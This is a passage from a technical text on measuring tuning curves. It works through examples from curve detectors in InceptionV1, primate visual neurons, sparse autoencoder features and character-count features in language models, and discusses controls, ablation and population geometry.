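Filling in the blanks often narrows the claim. The vision transformer's corner feature misses corners that fall across two patches, so it could at most support a claim about shifts of whole patches. Le and colleagues' result becomes a claim about the average response to small sets of faces under three separate changes, and it doesn't cover combinations of those changes.

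For the saturating unit, the claim might be: "We tested 50 upright, centred, full-contrast pictures that each give an input of 10. The output stays within 10% of 5 if we make only one change at a time: rotating the picture by up to 30°, shifting it by up to 8 pixels or reducing its contrast by up to half. The output falls to 2 with any two of these changes at full strength, and to 0 with all three."

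## Checking the curve against natural images and downstream use

A tuning curve measured with drawn shapes may not describe how a unit responds to photographs. For the most V4-like units in AlexNet's last layer, the best photograph produced on average more than eight times the activation of the best shape, so a curve measured with those shapes covers only about the bottom eighth of their activation range.

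The experimenter checks a tuning curve by collecting photographs from across the unit's activation range, labeling what each one shows without seeing its activation, and comparing the labels with the tuning curve's predictions. If the unit responds most strongly to drawn arcs at 45°, then most of the photographs that strongly activate it should show curves near 45°, and few should show curves facing the other way.

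### One curve detector across a dataset

The researchers who studied InceptionV1's curve detectors ran this check on one of the ten, unit 379 in layer 3b, or 3b:379. The unit is active in about 11% of cases, and the number of cases falls off exponentially as the activation rises. The researchers sampled images at random from each part of the range, using the sum before ReLU:

- The strongest activations came from curves that resemble the optimized image.
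- Weak activations came from flawed curves, which were too flat or at the wrong angle.
- Sums near zero came mostly from straight lines and pictures without arcs.
- The most negative sums came from curves more than 45° away from the preferred orientation.

This agrees with the orientation sweep at both ends of the range.

One of the researchers labelled over 800 images without seeing the activations, because it is easy to find a curve in a photograph if you already know that a curve detector responded to it. The images came in equal numbers from successive bins, each 100 units of activation wide. A "curve" had to have roughly the preferred orientation and cross most of the picture. An "imperfect curve" had at least one serious defect, an "opposing curve" was more than 45° from the preferred orientation, and everything else was "unrelated".

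The labels separated cleanly by activation, but many images that activated the unit were labelled "unrelated". To find out why, the researchers calculated how much each input from the previous layer contributed to 3b:379's weighted sum, by multiplying the input's activation by its weight. They then optimized an image to match those contributions. In many cases this image revealed a faint curve that the labeller had missed. After hundreds of curves, the labeller had also begun to see afterimages and could no longer tell faint curves from illusions. The researchers suggest that the unit may be better than a person at spotting such curves.

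That may be right, but the evidence is partly circular. The unit's strong positive weights come from earlier curve detectors arranged along a curve, so almost anything that excites it, even an accidental arrangement of texture, will tend to produce a curved picture. Having a second person label enlarged photographs without seeing these pictures would be a more independent check.

### Weighing cases by expected activation

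The labels also need weighting, because equal samples from each bin greatly overrepresent strong activations. Weighting by frequency alone has the opposite problem. The unit is silent in 89% of cases and weakly active in most of the rest, so the strong activations become too rare to see on the plot. The researchers instead weighted each activation a by its size as well as its probability:

contribution of a = a · p(a)

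Summing this over all activations gives the unit's expected (average) activation. Curves and imperfect curves contributed 55% of it. The reason for this measure is that later layers receive the activation multiplied by a weight, so an activation of 200 contributes twice as much as one of 100, and an activation of zero contributes nothing.

An exponential distribution shows where most of the total comes from. If m is the unit's average activation when it is active, then:

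| Activation | Share of active cases | Share of expected activation |
|---|---|---|
| Above m | 37% | 74% |
| Above 3m | 5% | 20% |
| Above 5m | 0.7% | 4% |

Half of the expected activation comes from activations below about 1.7m. The 55% figure therefore depends heavily on the weaker responses, where the curves are faint and the labels are least reliable. If many of the "unrelated" images do contain curves, the true share is higher.

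The measure also assumes that later layers use activations in proportion to their size. Max pooling, which passes on only the highest activation among neighbouring positions, gives strong activations more influence than the measure does. An activation of zero adds nothing to the measure, so curves that the unit misses don't lower its score, and a unit that responded to one curve in a hundred and to nothing else would score 100%.

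The researchers decided against reporting how many of the dataset's curves the unit detects, because labelling errors would make the figure unreliable. Under the same exponential assumption, activations above 3m make up about 0.55% of all cases. If the labeller wrongly saw a curve in 1% of the silent cases, those errors would make up 0.89% of all cases and outnumber the strong activations.

Optimized images, as well as photographs, can be used to study the middle of the range. *Using deep learning to probe the neural code for images*, a 2019 study of monkey V1, trained a network to predict the firing of V1 neurons, then adjusted images of random noise until the predicted rate reached a chosen target, which could be below the maximum. The same search would work on an artificial unit, though the resulting images may be as unlike photographs as other optimized images are.

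### The dispute over simple and natural stimuli

Physiologists have long disagreed about how far to trust simple stimuli. In December 2005, *Nature Neuroscience* published essays on both sides. Felsen and Dan (2005), in *A natural approach to studying vision*, argue that most ideas about sensory processing come from simple stimuli with a few adjustable properties, and that natural stimuli are vital for learning how the brain handles real scenes. Rust and Movshon (2005), in *In praise of artifice*, argue against this general approach, writing that probing neurons with natural images is "so fraught with difficulty that it is not useful".

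Their main objection is that the properties of natural images are correlated, so it is hard to tell which one a cell responds to. Analysts can correct for these correlations in a simple system, but in an unfamiliar one they have to assume something about the computation they are trying to discover.

In *What is the other 85% of V1 doing?*, slides based on a chapter written with David Field, Olshausen argues against relying on simple stimuli. Nobody can test every possible stimulus, so any choice of stimuli assumes a theory. Olshausen asks whether the division into simple and complex cells is real or a result of testing cells with bars of light.

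The 85% figure is rough. Olshausen estimates that physiologists have adequately sampled only 40% of V1 neurons, because electrodes tend to miss small or quiet cells. Models of the time predicted perhaps 40% of the explainable variation in responses to natural scenes. Multiplying the two gives 16%, which leaves about 85% unexplained.

Rust and Movshon think that such figures mostly reflect outdated models. Researchers usually model responses to natural images with one or two filters followed by a threshold. By 2005 physiologists had discovered, using synthetic stimuli, that V1 neurons also adjust to brightness and contrast, adapt over time and respond to the surroundings of their receptive fields. We should expect a model without these mechanisms to fail on photographs.

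Rust and Movshon add that nobody has shown a V1 response to natural images that the fuller model can't capture. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they also acknowledge that nobody could yet fit that model to an individual cell, so there were no predictions to test against a cell's responses to photographs.

Felsen, Touryan and colleagues (2005) found direct evidence that the type of stimulus matters. In *Cortical sensitivity to visual features in natural scenes*, they identified the features that cells in the visual cortex respond to, then presented those features in natural images and in random patterns. Complex cells were markedly more sensitive to their features in the natural images, but simple cells were not. The difference came from how phases line up in natural images, as they do at an edge, and not from the mix of spatial frequencies. A tuning curve measured with random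 patterns could therefore have the right peak but underestimate a complex cell's response in a real scene.

The starting image can matter too. *Context-dependent selectivity to natural images in the retina* measured which small change to a natural image would most increase a retinal cell's response. It found that the best change sometimes varied systematically with the image, so a single most exciting stimulus cannot summarize the cell.

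Predictive models of mouse V1 further support the case for natural images. Ding and colleagues note that experimenters who choose gratings make strong assumptions about what a neuron ignores. Their own search did not start from gratings, and it revealed two-part receptive fields that are clearly not simple patches of stripes. Natural images gave them the idea behind the bird-outline test, but they still needed gratings in that test to find out what kinds of boundary the modelled neurons preferred.

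Rust and Movshon recommend a similar division between natural and artificial stimuli. They accept that natural images may be the best or only way to begin in higher visual areas, where little is known about the circuitry. Once there is a hypothesis, they would test it with artificial stimuli and then judge the resulting model by how well it predicts responses to natural ones.

Both synthetic and natural stimuli can mislead. Heilbron and de Lange (2026), in *Higher-level spatial prediction in natural vision across mouse visual cortex*, point out that most evidence that the sensory cortex predicts its input comes from simple, highly predictable stimuli, which may encourage the effect under study, so they used natural scenes instead. *In Praise of Artifice Reloaded* warns that a model can do well on a large database of natural images and still misrepresent basic visual effects, such as masking,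 in which one pattern makes another harder to see. Testing with simple artificial stimuli revealed the fault and helped to correct it.

For artificial units there is little reason to choose between the two tests, since both take little compute. The order may depend on the layer. Edges and curves are obvious candidates in early layers, so it makes sense to start with a sweep. In deeper layers, looking at photographs is more likely to reveal the right property, as it did for the unit that detects the tops of cups and pans.

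### Looking outside the stimulus family

A well-chosen sample of natural images can reveal a neuron's responses to fur, text or faces that no sweep of arcs can, however large.

Suppose a curve detector also responds strongly to an unrelated texture that appears in one image in 10,000. A random sample of 800 images has an 8% chance of including the texture. If the experimenter instead draws 100 images from those with activations above 3m, the chance rises to 84%, because only 0.55% of all images exceed that threshold and the texture appears in 1.8% of those.

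A weak secondary response is much harder to find. If the texture's activation is below m, it falls in a range with about 7% of all images, and a sample of 100 images from that range has only a 13% chance of including the texture. Purity is therefore hardest to establish at low activations, which also contribute a good part of the unit's expected activation.

A dataset can only contain what somebody photographed. To go further, an experimenter can describe the unit in words and generate new images that test the description. *Letting the neural code speak*, from May 2026, did this for 438 neurons in monkey V1 and 205 in V4, using digital twins of the neurons:

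1. The language model Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote a detailed caption for each photograph, covering colours, textures, positions and lighting.
2. For each neuron, Gemini read the captions of the 15 photographs with the highest predicted responses and wrote a short hypothesis about what they shared. For neurons that images could also suppress, it did the same with the 15 lowest.
3. Gemini turned each hypothesis into several varied prompts, from which the image generator Imagen 4.0 made new pictures.
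4. A search rotated, resized and shifted each picture to get the most extreme response from the digital twin.

The same search on random photographs served as a baseline. The table gives the share of neurons whose response reached the threshold, measured against the digital twin's responses to natural images:

| Area and test | Described images | Random images |
|---|---|---|
| V4, above the 95th percentile | 96.1% | 8.8% |
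| V4, above the 99th percentile | 84.4% | 0.0% |
| V4, below the 5th percentile | 97.6% | 13.3% |
| V1, above the 95th percentile | 96.1% | 8.1% |
| V1, below the 5th percentile | 56.6% | 23.5% |

The descriptions clearly contain information about the neurons, but the gap may be somewhat exaggerated because the first column counts the best of several pictures for each neuron. Without any search, the best of ten random photographs would pass the 95th percentile for 40% of neurons, so the 8.8% baseline probably uses fewer photographs per neuron. Chance still can't easily explain the results at the 99th percentile, which the best of ten random photographs would pass for about 10% of neurons.

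The 95th percentile is also a fairly lenient threshold. Of 1.2 million photographs, 60,000 lie above it, while the hypothesis came from the top 15. One V4 neuron responded to glossy, eye-like shapes, and its description produced suitable pictures, but they did not fully capture the neuron's invariance to background colour.

The researchers tested the new images only on the digital twins, not on the monkeys. They kept only the neurons that the twins predicted well, 84% of those recorded in V1 and 52% of those in V4. The captioning model, the image generator and the V4 twin were also all trained on data that overlaps with ImageNet, so they could share blind spots. An artificial unit avoids the first two problems because the experimenter can show the new images to the unit itself.

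The language descriptions often got the feature right but not its position, size or angle, so the method needed the search in step 4. A sweep measures those properties, but only once the experimenter knows what to draw.

Pictures that fit the description show whether the described feature is enough to drive the neuron, but not whether something else also drives it. To test for other responses, the experimenter should ask for pictures that break the description in specific ways. For a curve detector, these might be fur without curved outlines, printed text or a bundle of straight wires. A strong response to any of them would be a counterexample to the claim that the neuron responds only to curves.

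### Whether the network uses the response

A unit can respond to curves in photographs as the sweep predicts and still have almost no effect on the network's output. Later layers may give it small weights, or other units may supply the same information. *Ablation* tests for this by removing the unit's influence, usually by setting its activation to zero, and measuring how much worse the network performs.

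Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, ablated units in three image classifiers and compared the damage with each unit's *class selectivity*:

(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average for all other classes. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, selectivity hardly predicted the damage from ablation (rank correlation 0.095). In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so ablating more selective channels tended to do less harm. In a ResNet trained on ImageNet, ablating selective channels was no more harmful than ablating others.

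A large effect on a few classes may barely change overall accuracy. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, removed a unit that responds to beds from an AlexNet trained to recognize 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. An average loss of 0.2 points over 365 classes is a total of about 73 points, and these two classes account for roughly half of it. For more than half of the units in the same layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

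Zhou and colleagues conclude that class selectivity predicts a unit's importance for individual classes reasonably well. Barrett and colleagues are less convinced, putting the correlation at about 0.22 and noting that some highly selective units were critical for a class but many were unimportant. Selectivity therefore accounts for only about 5% of the variation in importance, which makes it a poor way to identify the units that matter.

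Redundancy makes single ablations hard to interpret. Suppose a later unit responds whenever two identical curve detectors have a combined activation above 5, and each gives 10 for a curve. The later unit still responds to the curve if either detector is removed, and stops only if both are. Zhou and colleagues also removed units in groups, choosing at each step the one that most reduced accuracy for a given class. Removing ten units this way lowered that accuracy by more than 40 points on average, while removing random units made a negligible difference.

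Ablation also can't show whether a network needed to learn selective units, because it removes them from a network that developed around them. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, therefore changed the training instead. They minimized

loss = classification error − α · average class selectivity

A negative α penalizes selectivity, and a positive α rewards it. They trained 20 copies of each network at each setting. For ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, the results were:

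| Average selectivity | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.35 (α = 0) | 51.6% |
| 0.22 (α = −1) | 53.6% |
| 0.12 (α = −3) | About the same as at α = 0 |

Accuracy fell steadily as selectivity dropped below about 0.10. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy even at the smallest setting, and accuracy was down to about 25% at α = 5. Leavitt and Morcos cut selectivity by a factor of about 20 in a ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10 and lost only around 2 percentage points of accuracy.

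The penalty could have shifted selectivity from single units into combinations of units. Leavitt and Morcos tested this by searching for the weighted combination with the highest class selectivity. This maximum also fell as the penalty grew, so the networks seem to have become less selective overall.

In *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, Lindsay (2022) takes results like these as a warning that single-cell tuning matters far less than neuroscientists have assumed. The evidence on tuning curves doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because most of these experiments measured selectivity for classes. A curve detector may be sharply tuned for orientation yet respond about equally to wheels, bowls and clocks. If its average activation is 1.2 for its best class and 1.0 for the rest, its class selectivity is only 0.09. Morcos and colleagues state that they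 did not examine selectivity for features.

In the closest test of orientation tuning, however, Ukita found in 2018 that removing highly orientation-selective units from convolutional networks reduced accuracy more than removing weakly selective ones, according to Leavitt and Morcos. Networks with more orientation-selective units also tended to generalize better.

How much a unit matters can also depend on the test images. *Object recognition in primates* (2024) removed groups of filters from a V1 model whose outputs fed a classifier. When objects appeared on a plain gray background at a fixed size and angle, the filters for the two lowest spatial-frequency bands were enough to classify them well. These filters became less useful as the images varied more.

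To test whether a network uses a curve detector, it therefore makes sense to remove similar detectors together and measure accuracy on images where a curve at the detector's preferred orientation distinguishes one class from another. The effect can be compared with that of removing a random group of the same size with similar average activations. The result also depends on what value replaces the removed activations. Morcos and colleagues found that fixing units at their average activation did more damage than fixing them at zero. A unit like 3b:379 sends zero to the next layer 89% of the time, so fixing it at its average would add a faint curve signal to nearly every image.

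## Sweeping a population of features

Most of the sweeps so far recorded individual units. A short calculation shows why a unit may not be the right thing to record. Suppose a layer of two units represents a curve's orientation θ as

(cos θ, sin θ)

The first unit's tuning curve peaks at 0° and the second's at 90°. Now read the layer along a different direction, by adding cos θ₀ times the first activation to sin θ₀ times the second:

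cos θ₀ cos θ + sin θ₀ sin θ = cos(θ − θ₀)

The result is the same smooth curve with its peak at θ₀. Someone who chose an angle at random, such as 37°, would find what looks like a perfect detector for that angle. A smooth tuning curve alone is therefore no evidence that the recorded direction has any special role in the network.

The same thing happens in larger layers. If a layer has 100 units and orientation moves the activations within a single plane, a random direction has on average 2% of its squared length in that plane. Its tuning curve has the same shape as the best one but is only about 14% as tall, a difference that scaling all curves to the same height would hide. Sweeping a few hundred random directions alongside the units is a control that takes little compute. If the units' curves are no taller or narrower than the random ones, the sweep gives no reason to single out the units.

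### When the population fixes the tuning curves

Dorrell, Latham and Whittington (2026), in *Convex Efficient Coding*, work out when a population's neurons do form a special set of axes. They describe a population by its *representational similarity*, the dot product of its responses to each pair of stimuli. Rotating the axes, as in the calculation above, changes the tuning curves but not these dot products. Fewer rotations are possible if responses cannot be negative, as with firing rates and ReLU outputs.

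Take two neurons and three stimuli:

| Stimulus | Original neurons | Rotated neurons |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 and 1 | 3.16 and 0 |
| B | 2 and 2 | 2.53 and 1.26 |
| C | 1 and 3 | 1.90 and 2.53 |

The dot product of the responses to A and B is 8 in both columns, and the dot products for the other pairs of stimuli also match. But from A to C, the first neuron's response falls by 67% in the original pair and by 40% in the rotated pair. Adding two stimuli, one that produces responses of 4 and 0 in the original neurons and another that produces 0 and 4, removes this ambiguity. Any rotation would make one of these responses negative unless it only swapped the two neurons, so the original tuning curves are the only ones possible, apart from the order of the neurons.

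The general theorem works the same way, with each stimulus plotted as a point in a space that has one axis per neuron. If the region spanned by the points encloses at least one of a certain family of ellipsoids around the mean response, and touches that ellipsoid only in certain directions, every permissible rotation only reorders the neurons. Roughly, this condition requires the neurons' tuning to be different enough. Dorrell and colleagues prove that it is sufficient and conjecture that it is also necessary. In their examples, two cells that each fire at a different place along a track satisfy the condition, unless their preferred places overlap too much.

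They also apply the test to grid cells, which fire at the points of a regular lattice as an animal moves. Two cells with different lattice spacings pass unless one lattice's frequency is close to a whole-number multiple of the other's. This would explain why grid cells with different spacings form separate groups in the brain.

The theorem supports the use of single-neuron tuning curves, but only under limited conditions. It assumes that the population has the best possible similarity structure for its task and energy use, which a trained network reaches only approximately. Conditions of this kind are also computationally hard to check for large populations. The theorem does not support tuning curves where activations can be negative, as in the sums before ReLU and the *residual stream* of a transformer, the running list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to.

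### Three readings of the same curves

The ten curve detectors in layer 3b of InceptionV1 leave gaps between their preferred orientations. Gorton tested whether the gaps belong to the layer or only to its list of units, by training sparse autoencoders on the network's activations. A sparse autoencoder approximates each list of activations x as

x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Each dᵢ is the direction of a feature, and fᵢ(x) is that feature's activation, which training keeps at zero for most inputs. For 3b, Gorton used the branch of the layer that contains most of the curve detectors and gave the autoencoder eight times as many features as the branch has units.

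Gorton then presented drawn curves like those of the original sweeps. Some features closely matched the known curve detectors, and others responded most strongly to orientations that those detectors missed. The layer therefore carried information about several of these orientations, in combinations of units that nobody had plotted. Gorton describes the work as a very early report and shows selected examples, which are not enough to tell how evenly the features cover the circle.

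The same autoencoder split a double curve detector into three main features. Two detect one curve each, and the third still detects both. Gorton suspected that the third was an autoencoder error and trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty on total activation. As the penalty increased, the highest activation of the two-curve feature fell and those of the single-curve features rose. This result fits Gorton's suspicion, but it also means the height of a feature's tuning curve depends on a setting the researcher chose.

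Gorton's replication also showed that a widely used copy of InceptionV1 differed slightly from the original in its normalization layers, which significantly changed the network's behaviour. Anyone who repeats a published sweep should first check that their copy of the network gives the same activations as the original.

Fel and colleagues offered a third interpretation of the curves in June 2026. Their *block-sparse featurizer* replaces each direction with a block of several directions. The version they used here projects the activations onto every block, keeps the few blocks with the longest projections, and rebuilds the activations from those. The length of the projection measures how strongly a concept is present. The position within the block shows which variant of the concept is present, such as a curve's orientation.

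One block of 16 dimensions stayed active at every orientation of the drawn curves, so its radial tuning curve is a single connected shape around the centre instead of a petal. A plot of the block's length alone is easy to misread. If the block's position moved around a perfect circle as the orientation changed, its length would stay constant, as the complex unit's activation did in the phase sweep. The tuning curve would then be flat, even though the position would encode the orientation exactly.

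There is also little point in plotting a tuning curve for each of the block's 16 coordinates, because rotating the axes inside the block changes all 16 curves without changing the block's contribution. Fel and colleagues therefore choose new axes with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most.

Blocks can also be useful when researchers don't know of a family of detectors in advance. In DINOv3, a vision transformer from 2025, Fel and colleagues found a block that seemed to follow lighting. They rendered twelve three-dimensional models while moving the sun around and above them, and the block's length tracked the measured brightness at every height of the sun.

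### Splitting the curve block into harmonics

To see how the block encodes orientation, Fel and colleagues recorded its contribution m(θ) at 1,800 orientations and broke it down into a Fourier series:

m(θ) = m₀ + Σ (a_ω cos ωθ + b_ω sin ωθ)

The sum runs over whole numbers ω. The coefficients a_ω and b_ω are vectors because m(θ) has many dimensions. Mode ω completes ω cycles as the curve turns through 360°. Its share of the variance is |a_ω|² + |b_ω|² divided by the total over all modes.

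The first three modes account for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance, or 89% together. A Fourier series can describe any curve, including noise, so Fel and colleagues compared these shares with a null baseline. They kept the first mode of the block's input, replaced everything else with random noise of equal energy, and passed the result through the same block. The second and third modes then accounted for only 0.04% of the variance each. Without added noise they accounted for none, so the block does not create them itself.

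The baseline rules out noise but not a more ordinary explanation. Random noise spreads its energy over hundreds of modes, so almost any smooth curve would beat it at ω = 2. Consider a family of units with identical Gaussian tuning curves at different preferred orientations. However they are spaced, the share of mode ω is proportional to exp(−ω²σ²), with σ in radians. For σ = 20°, a realistic width for a curve detector, this gives the last column below:

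| Mode | Repeats every | Curve block | Network's raw response | Gaussian units, σ = 20° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 360° | 58.9% | 43.6% | 43% |
| 2 | 180° | 18.3% | 25.9% | 30% |
| 3 | 120° | 12.0% | 16.8% | 16% |
| 4 | 90° | 7.2% | 7.4% | 7% |

The raw response is very close to what a set of ordinary bell-shaped curves would produce. The higher modes are real, but they may only reflect tuning that is narrower than a cosine. A baseline of shifted bell curves would better test whether the network has a separate code that repeats every 180°.

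Fel and colleagues conclude that curve units with echoes at 180° "are in fact reading from the second harmonic". This is geometrically possible, since a direction inside the plane of the second mode has a tuning curve of cos 2(θ − θ₀), with two equal peaks 180° apart. But input from line detectors is another likely cause of the echoes. Both explanations may be correct, as line detectors could produce the second mode. Measuring how much of each unit's response comes from the second mode, and then removing its input from line detectors, would help determine what causes the echoes.

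An automatic method can also find such symmetries. Gorton (2024), in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, trained a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, on InceptionV1's responses to 32 versions of each image: 16 rotations, each with and without a mirror reflection. The crosscoder predicts the activations for all 32 versions from those for the upright image. Each feature therefore has 32 predicted patterns, and comparing them shows which transformations leave the feature unchanged. The patterns for curve features match only after a full turn, while those for a line feature also match after half a turn. Comparing features after every rotation and reflection also grouped them into families that largely agree with those researchers had assembled by hand. The method needs no drawn stimuli, but its 22.5° steps are too coarse to measure the width of a narrow tuning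 curve.

### Counting characters in a line of text

A sweep over text can vary a count instead of an angle. Emails, code and scanned documents often have lines of limited width, so a language model that predicts them has to estimate whether the next word still fits on the line. The model receives only *tokens*, which are numbered words and pieces of words, and this input doesn't include the number of characters in each token.

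Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model, tracks the number of characters in a line. They removed the line breaks from varied prose and inserted new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters, in steps of 5, always at a word boundary. By the third line, the model usually predicted the breaks correctly at every width. For each token, the researchers counted the characters since the last line break, then averaged each feature's activation at each count. The features came from a trained decomposition containing 10 million features.

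Ten features had smooth tuning curves that varied strongly with the character count. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. The ranges widened as the count rose, much as animals' perception of number becomes less precise for larger numbers. At most counts, two neighbouring features were active, and one took over from the other as the count increased, as curve detectors do when a curve rotates.

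Gurnee and colleagues had dozens of features that seemed vaguely related to line breaks. Reading the texts that activated these features did not reveal how they differed, but testing the features on the synthetic text did.

Text is harder to control than a grating because the words change along with the count. Averaging over many passages removes most of that variation, but not the effect of line width. A count of 140 can occur only in lines at least 140 characters wide, which leaves three of the 28 widths. Gurnee and colleagues show three features that are active between about 20 and 45 characters, but one is active at every width, one mainly in wide lines, and one mainly near the end of a line. Their tuning curves for count alone would look nearly the same, but a heatmap of count against width would separate them.

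### The shape of the count

Gurnee and colleagues averaged the residual stream after the second layer at each of the 150 counts and applied PCA to the resulting points. Six dimensions captured 95% of the variance, and within them the points form one long, twisting curve. The model therefore doesn't store the count along a single direction, even though a weighted sum of the residual stream after the first layer predicts the count with an R² of 0.985. The linear prediction works because the curve still makes steady enough progress in one direction.

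The ten features trace the same curve. The sum of their directions, each multiplied by its activation, closely reproduces the curve, with slight kinks near the features. One can therefore describe the count either by which features are active and how strongly, or by its position on the curve, which is called a *feature manifold*.

Gurnee and colleagues also explain why the curve twists. If the counts lay at equal steps along a straight line from zero, the activation for 150 would be 150 times as large as for 1, which transformers handle poorly. Giving every count its own dimension would take 150 dimensions. A curve that bends through a few dimensions keeps all the points at a similar distance from zero while separating neighbours.

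This compression has a side effect called *ringing*, which can mislead anyone reading a tuning curve. Imagine positions around a circle, each of which should resemble only its immediate neighbours. Keep a constant and the first two Fourier modes, five dimensions in all. The similarity between two positions an angle δ apart is then

(1 + 2 cos δ + 2 cos 2δ) / 5

It starts at 1, falls to −0.25 at about 104°, and rises back to 0.2 at 180°. A feature read along one of these directions would have a second bump on the far side of the circle, even though it has no second preference. Gurnee and colleagues found such ripples in the count's representation, including in classifiers trained to recognize individual counts. A small second peak is therefore weak evidence that a feature detects two things.

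### Testing whether the model uses the count

A feature can follow the count without affecting where the model breaks a line. Gurnee and colleagues removed the main dimensions of the count from one early layer and compared the effect with that of removing a random set of the same size. The model's predictions got much worse only where the next token was a line break.

They then changed the count without changing the text. In their test prompt, lines are 50 characters wide, the current line has reached 42, and the next word is "aluminum". With its space and full stop, the word needs ten characters, so the model should start a new line. For each count c from the sweep, they replaced the activation a with

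a − μ₄₂ + μ_c

where μ_c is the average activation at count c. They made the change in three neighbouring early layers, at the last two tokens, and gave the earlier token a count six lower to keep the two consistent. The word fits if the count is 40 or less, so a low enough substitute should remove the line break, and changing the count did alter the prediction in this way. Restricting the change to the six dimensions was enough.

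This is stronger evidence of use than most tuning curves have. However, the substitution experiment used only one prompt. Both experiments also acted on the whole set of dimensions, so they show that the model uses the curve, but not that any one of the ten features has a separate function.

The curve also allows a comparison that a straight line would not. Suppose, for simplicity, that the model represents both the count i and the line width k as angles on a circle. Rotate the count's vector by a small angle ε and take its dot product with the width's vector. The result is

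cos(i + ε − k)

which is highest when the count is just short of the width, whatever the width is. If the model stored each number along a single line, the dot product would give i × k, which just grows with both. Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, whose weights perform approximately this rotation.

One such head gives similar outputs with 5 and with 17 characters left. Any response with a hump is ambiguous in this way, because it takes the same values on both sides of its peak. Other heads have humps at different distances from the end of the line, and the heads together resolve the ambiguity, so a tuning curve for a single head would understate the model's precision.

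The count is also less robust than the sweep suggests. Some of the heads that attend to the previous line break also attend to "@@", which marks positions in listings of code changes. Inserting these two characters into the aluminum prompt disrupted the prediction of a line break, even when the line stayed the same length. Most of the 180 two-character strings tested had a moderate effect. A few had a large one, mainly strings related to code, which a sweep over ordinary prose would never have included.

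### The count in open models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeated much of the analysis on open-weight models. It wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and measured how often each model predicted a line break where one was due. The small GPT-2 family from 2019 scored 12% to 20%, while Gemma 2 scored 71% to 78%. Pythia-410m scored 63.8% and the larger GPT-2-XL only 19.7%, so size was not the main factor. T-Tech suspects that the training data made the difference.

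In the stronger models, the average activations again lie on a smooth curve, though a simpler one than in Claude. Three dimensions capture 94% to 98% of the variance. Sparse autoencoder features have hill-shaped tuning curves. For example, one feature in Llama 3.1 8B peaks near 62 characters, and one in Gemma 2 9B peaks near 69. The peaks of the 20 features that vary most with the character count cover almost the whole line. Automatically written descriptions of these features often omitted their role in tracking position.

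The reproduction is good evidence that such features are common, but it does not show precisely what they count. Every document has the same width, so 62 characters since the last break always means 88 characters before the limit, and a feature for either quantity would give the same tuning curve. Repeating the sweep at a width of 100 would distinguish the two, because a feature for the characters used should still peak at 62, while one for the characters left should peak at 12.

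T-Tech did not intervene on the models, and its measurements suggest caution about inferring from a feature's tuning that the model uses it. A linear prediction of the count had an R² of 0.744 in Pythia-160m, which predicted only 36% of the breaks. The R² was lower in Gemma-3-4B, at 0.491, yet the Gemma 3 models predicted at least 64% of the breaks. How accurately the count can be read from a model is evidently a poor guide to how well the model uses it.

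### Grids of addition problems

Some text sweeps can cover every case in a chosen range. In 2025, Anthropic researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=" with a and b from 0 to 99. For each feature, they plotted the activation at the equals sign on a grid, with a on one axis and b on the other.

A horizontal or vertical band means the feature responds to one of the two numbers, and a diagonal band means it responds to their sum. Regularly spaced dots mean it responds to the numbers' last digits. One such feature is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, which is true of 200 of the 10,000 problems.

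Sweeping only one of the numbers could badly misrepresent this feature. With b fixed at 59, it responds to a = 6, 16, 26 and so on, but with b fixed at 58 it never responds. Averaging over b produces low bumps wherever a ends in 6 or 9, which looks like a weak preference for those digits and hides that the feature needs one number to end in 6 and the other in 9.

The grids also constrain how the model can compute a feature. Suppose a feature adds a contribution p(a) from the first number to a contribution q(b) from the second, and is active when the total is positive. Then

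[p(1) + q(4)] + [p(2) + q(3)] = [p(1) + q(3)] + [p(2) + q(4)]

If the feature responds to both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the left side is positive, so at least one bracket on the right must be positive too. The feature therefore also responds to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. This means the model cannot produce a clean diagonal line for "the sum is 5" in one step and needs intermediate features, such as the one for 6 and 9.

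When the model adds 36 + 59, one feature helps supply the final 5, while less precise features put the sum near 92. Together they give 95. Strongly suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 made the model answer 98, so the last digit changed but the rough size of the sum did not.

Even a complete grid shows the feature's activity only on addition prompts. The feature for 6 and 9 was also active in a table of astronomical observations, where a measurement that began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes would end at minute 45. It was also active in a reference to volume 36 of a journal founded in 1960, where it helped the model predict the year 1995. Replacing it with the feature for 9 and 9 changed the year to 1998. A sweep of "calc:" prompts would not have suggested either use, though both fit the description drawn from the grid.

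### One feature or the whole curve

The main worry about single features is that the autoencoder, not the network, determines how many there are. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) shows with a toy circle that an autoencoder can slightly reduce its error by covering the circle with more and narrower features, perhaps leaving fewer for rarer concepts. If that happens in practice, doubling the size of the autoencoder would narrow the tuning curves even though the network stayed the same. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) finds that features in current autoencoders each cover a local patch of a manifold, and concludes that only the whole group captures the manifold's geometry.

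The count features are a partial counterexample. Gurnee and colleagues compared decompositions of different sizes and found very similar tuning curves, including the widening ranges. They suggest that the start of the line acts as an anchor, since a count cannot go below zero. A circle of orientations has no starting point, so curve features may be less stable. Researchers who publish a feature's tuning curve should repeat the measurement with at least one other size of autoencoder.

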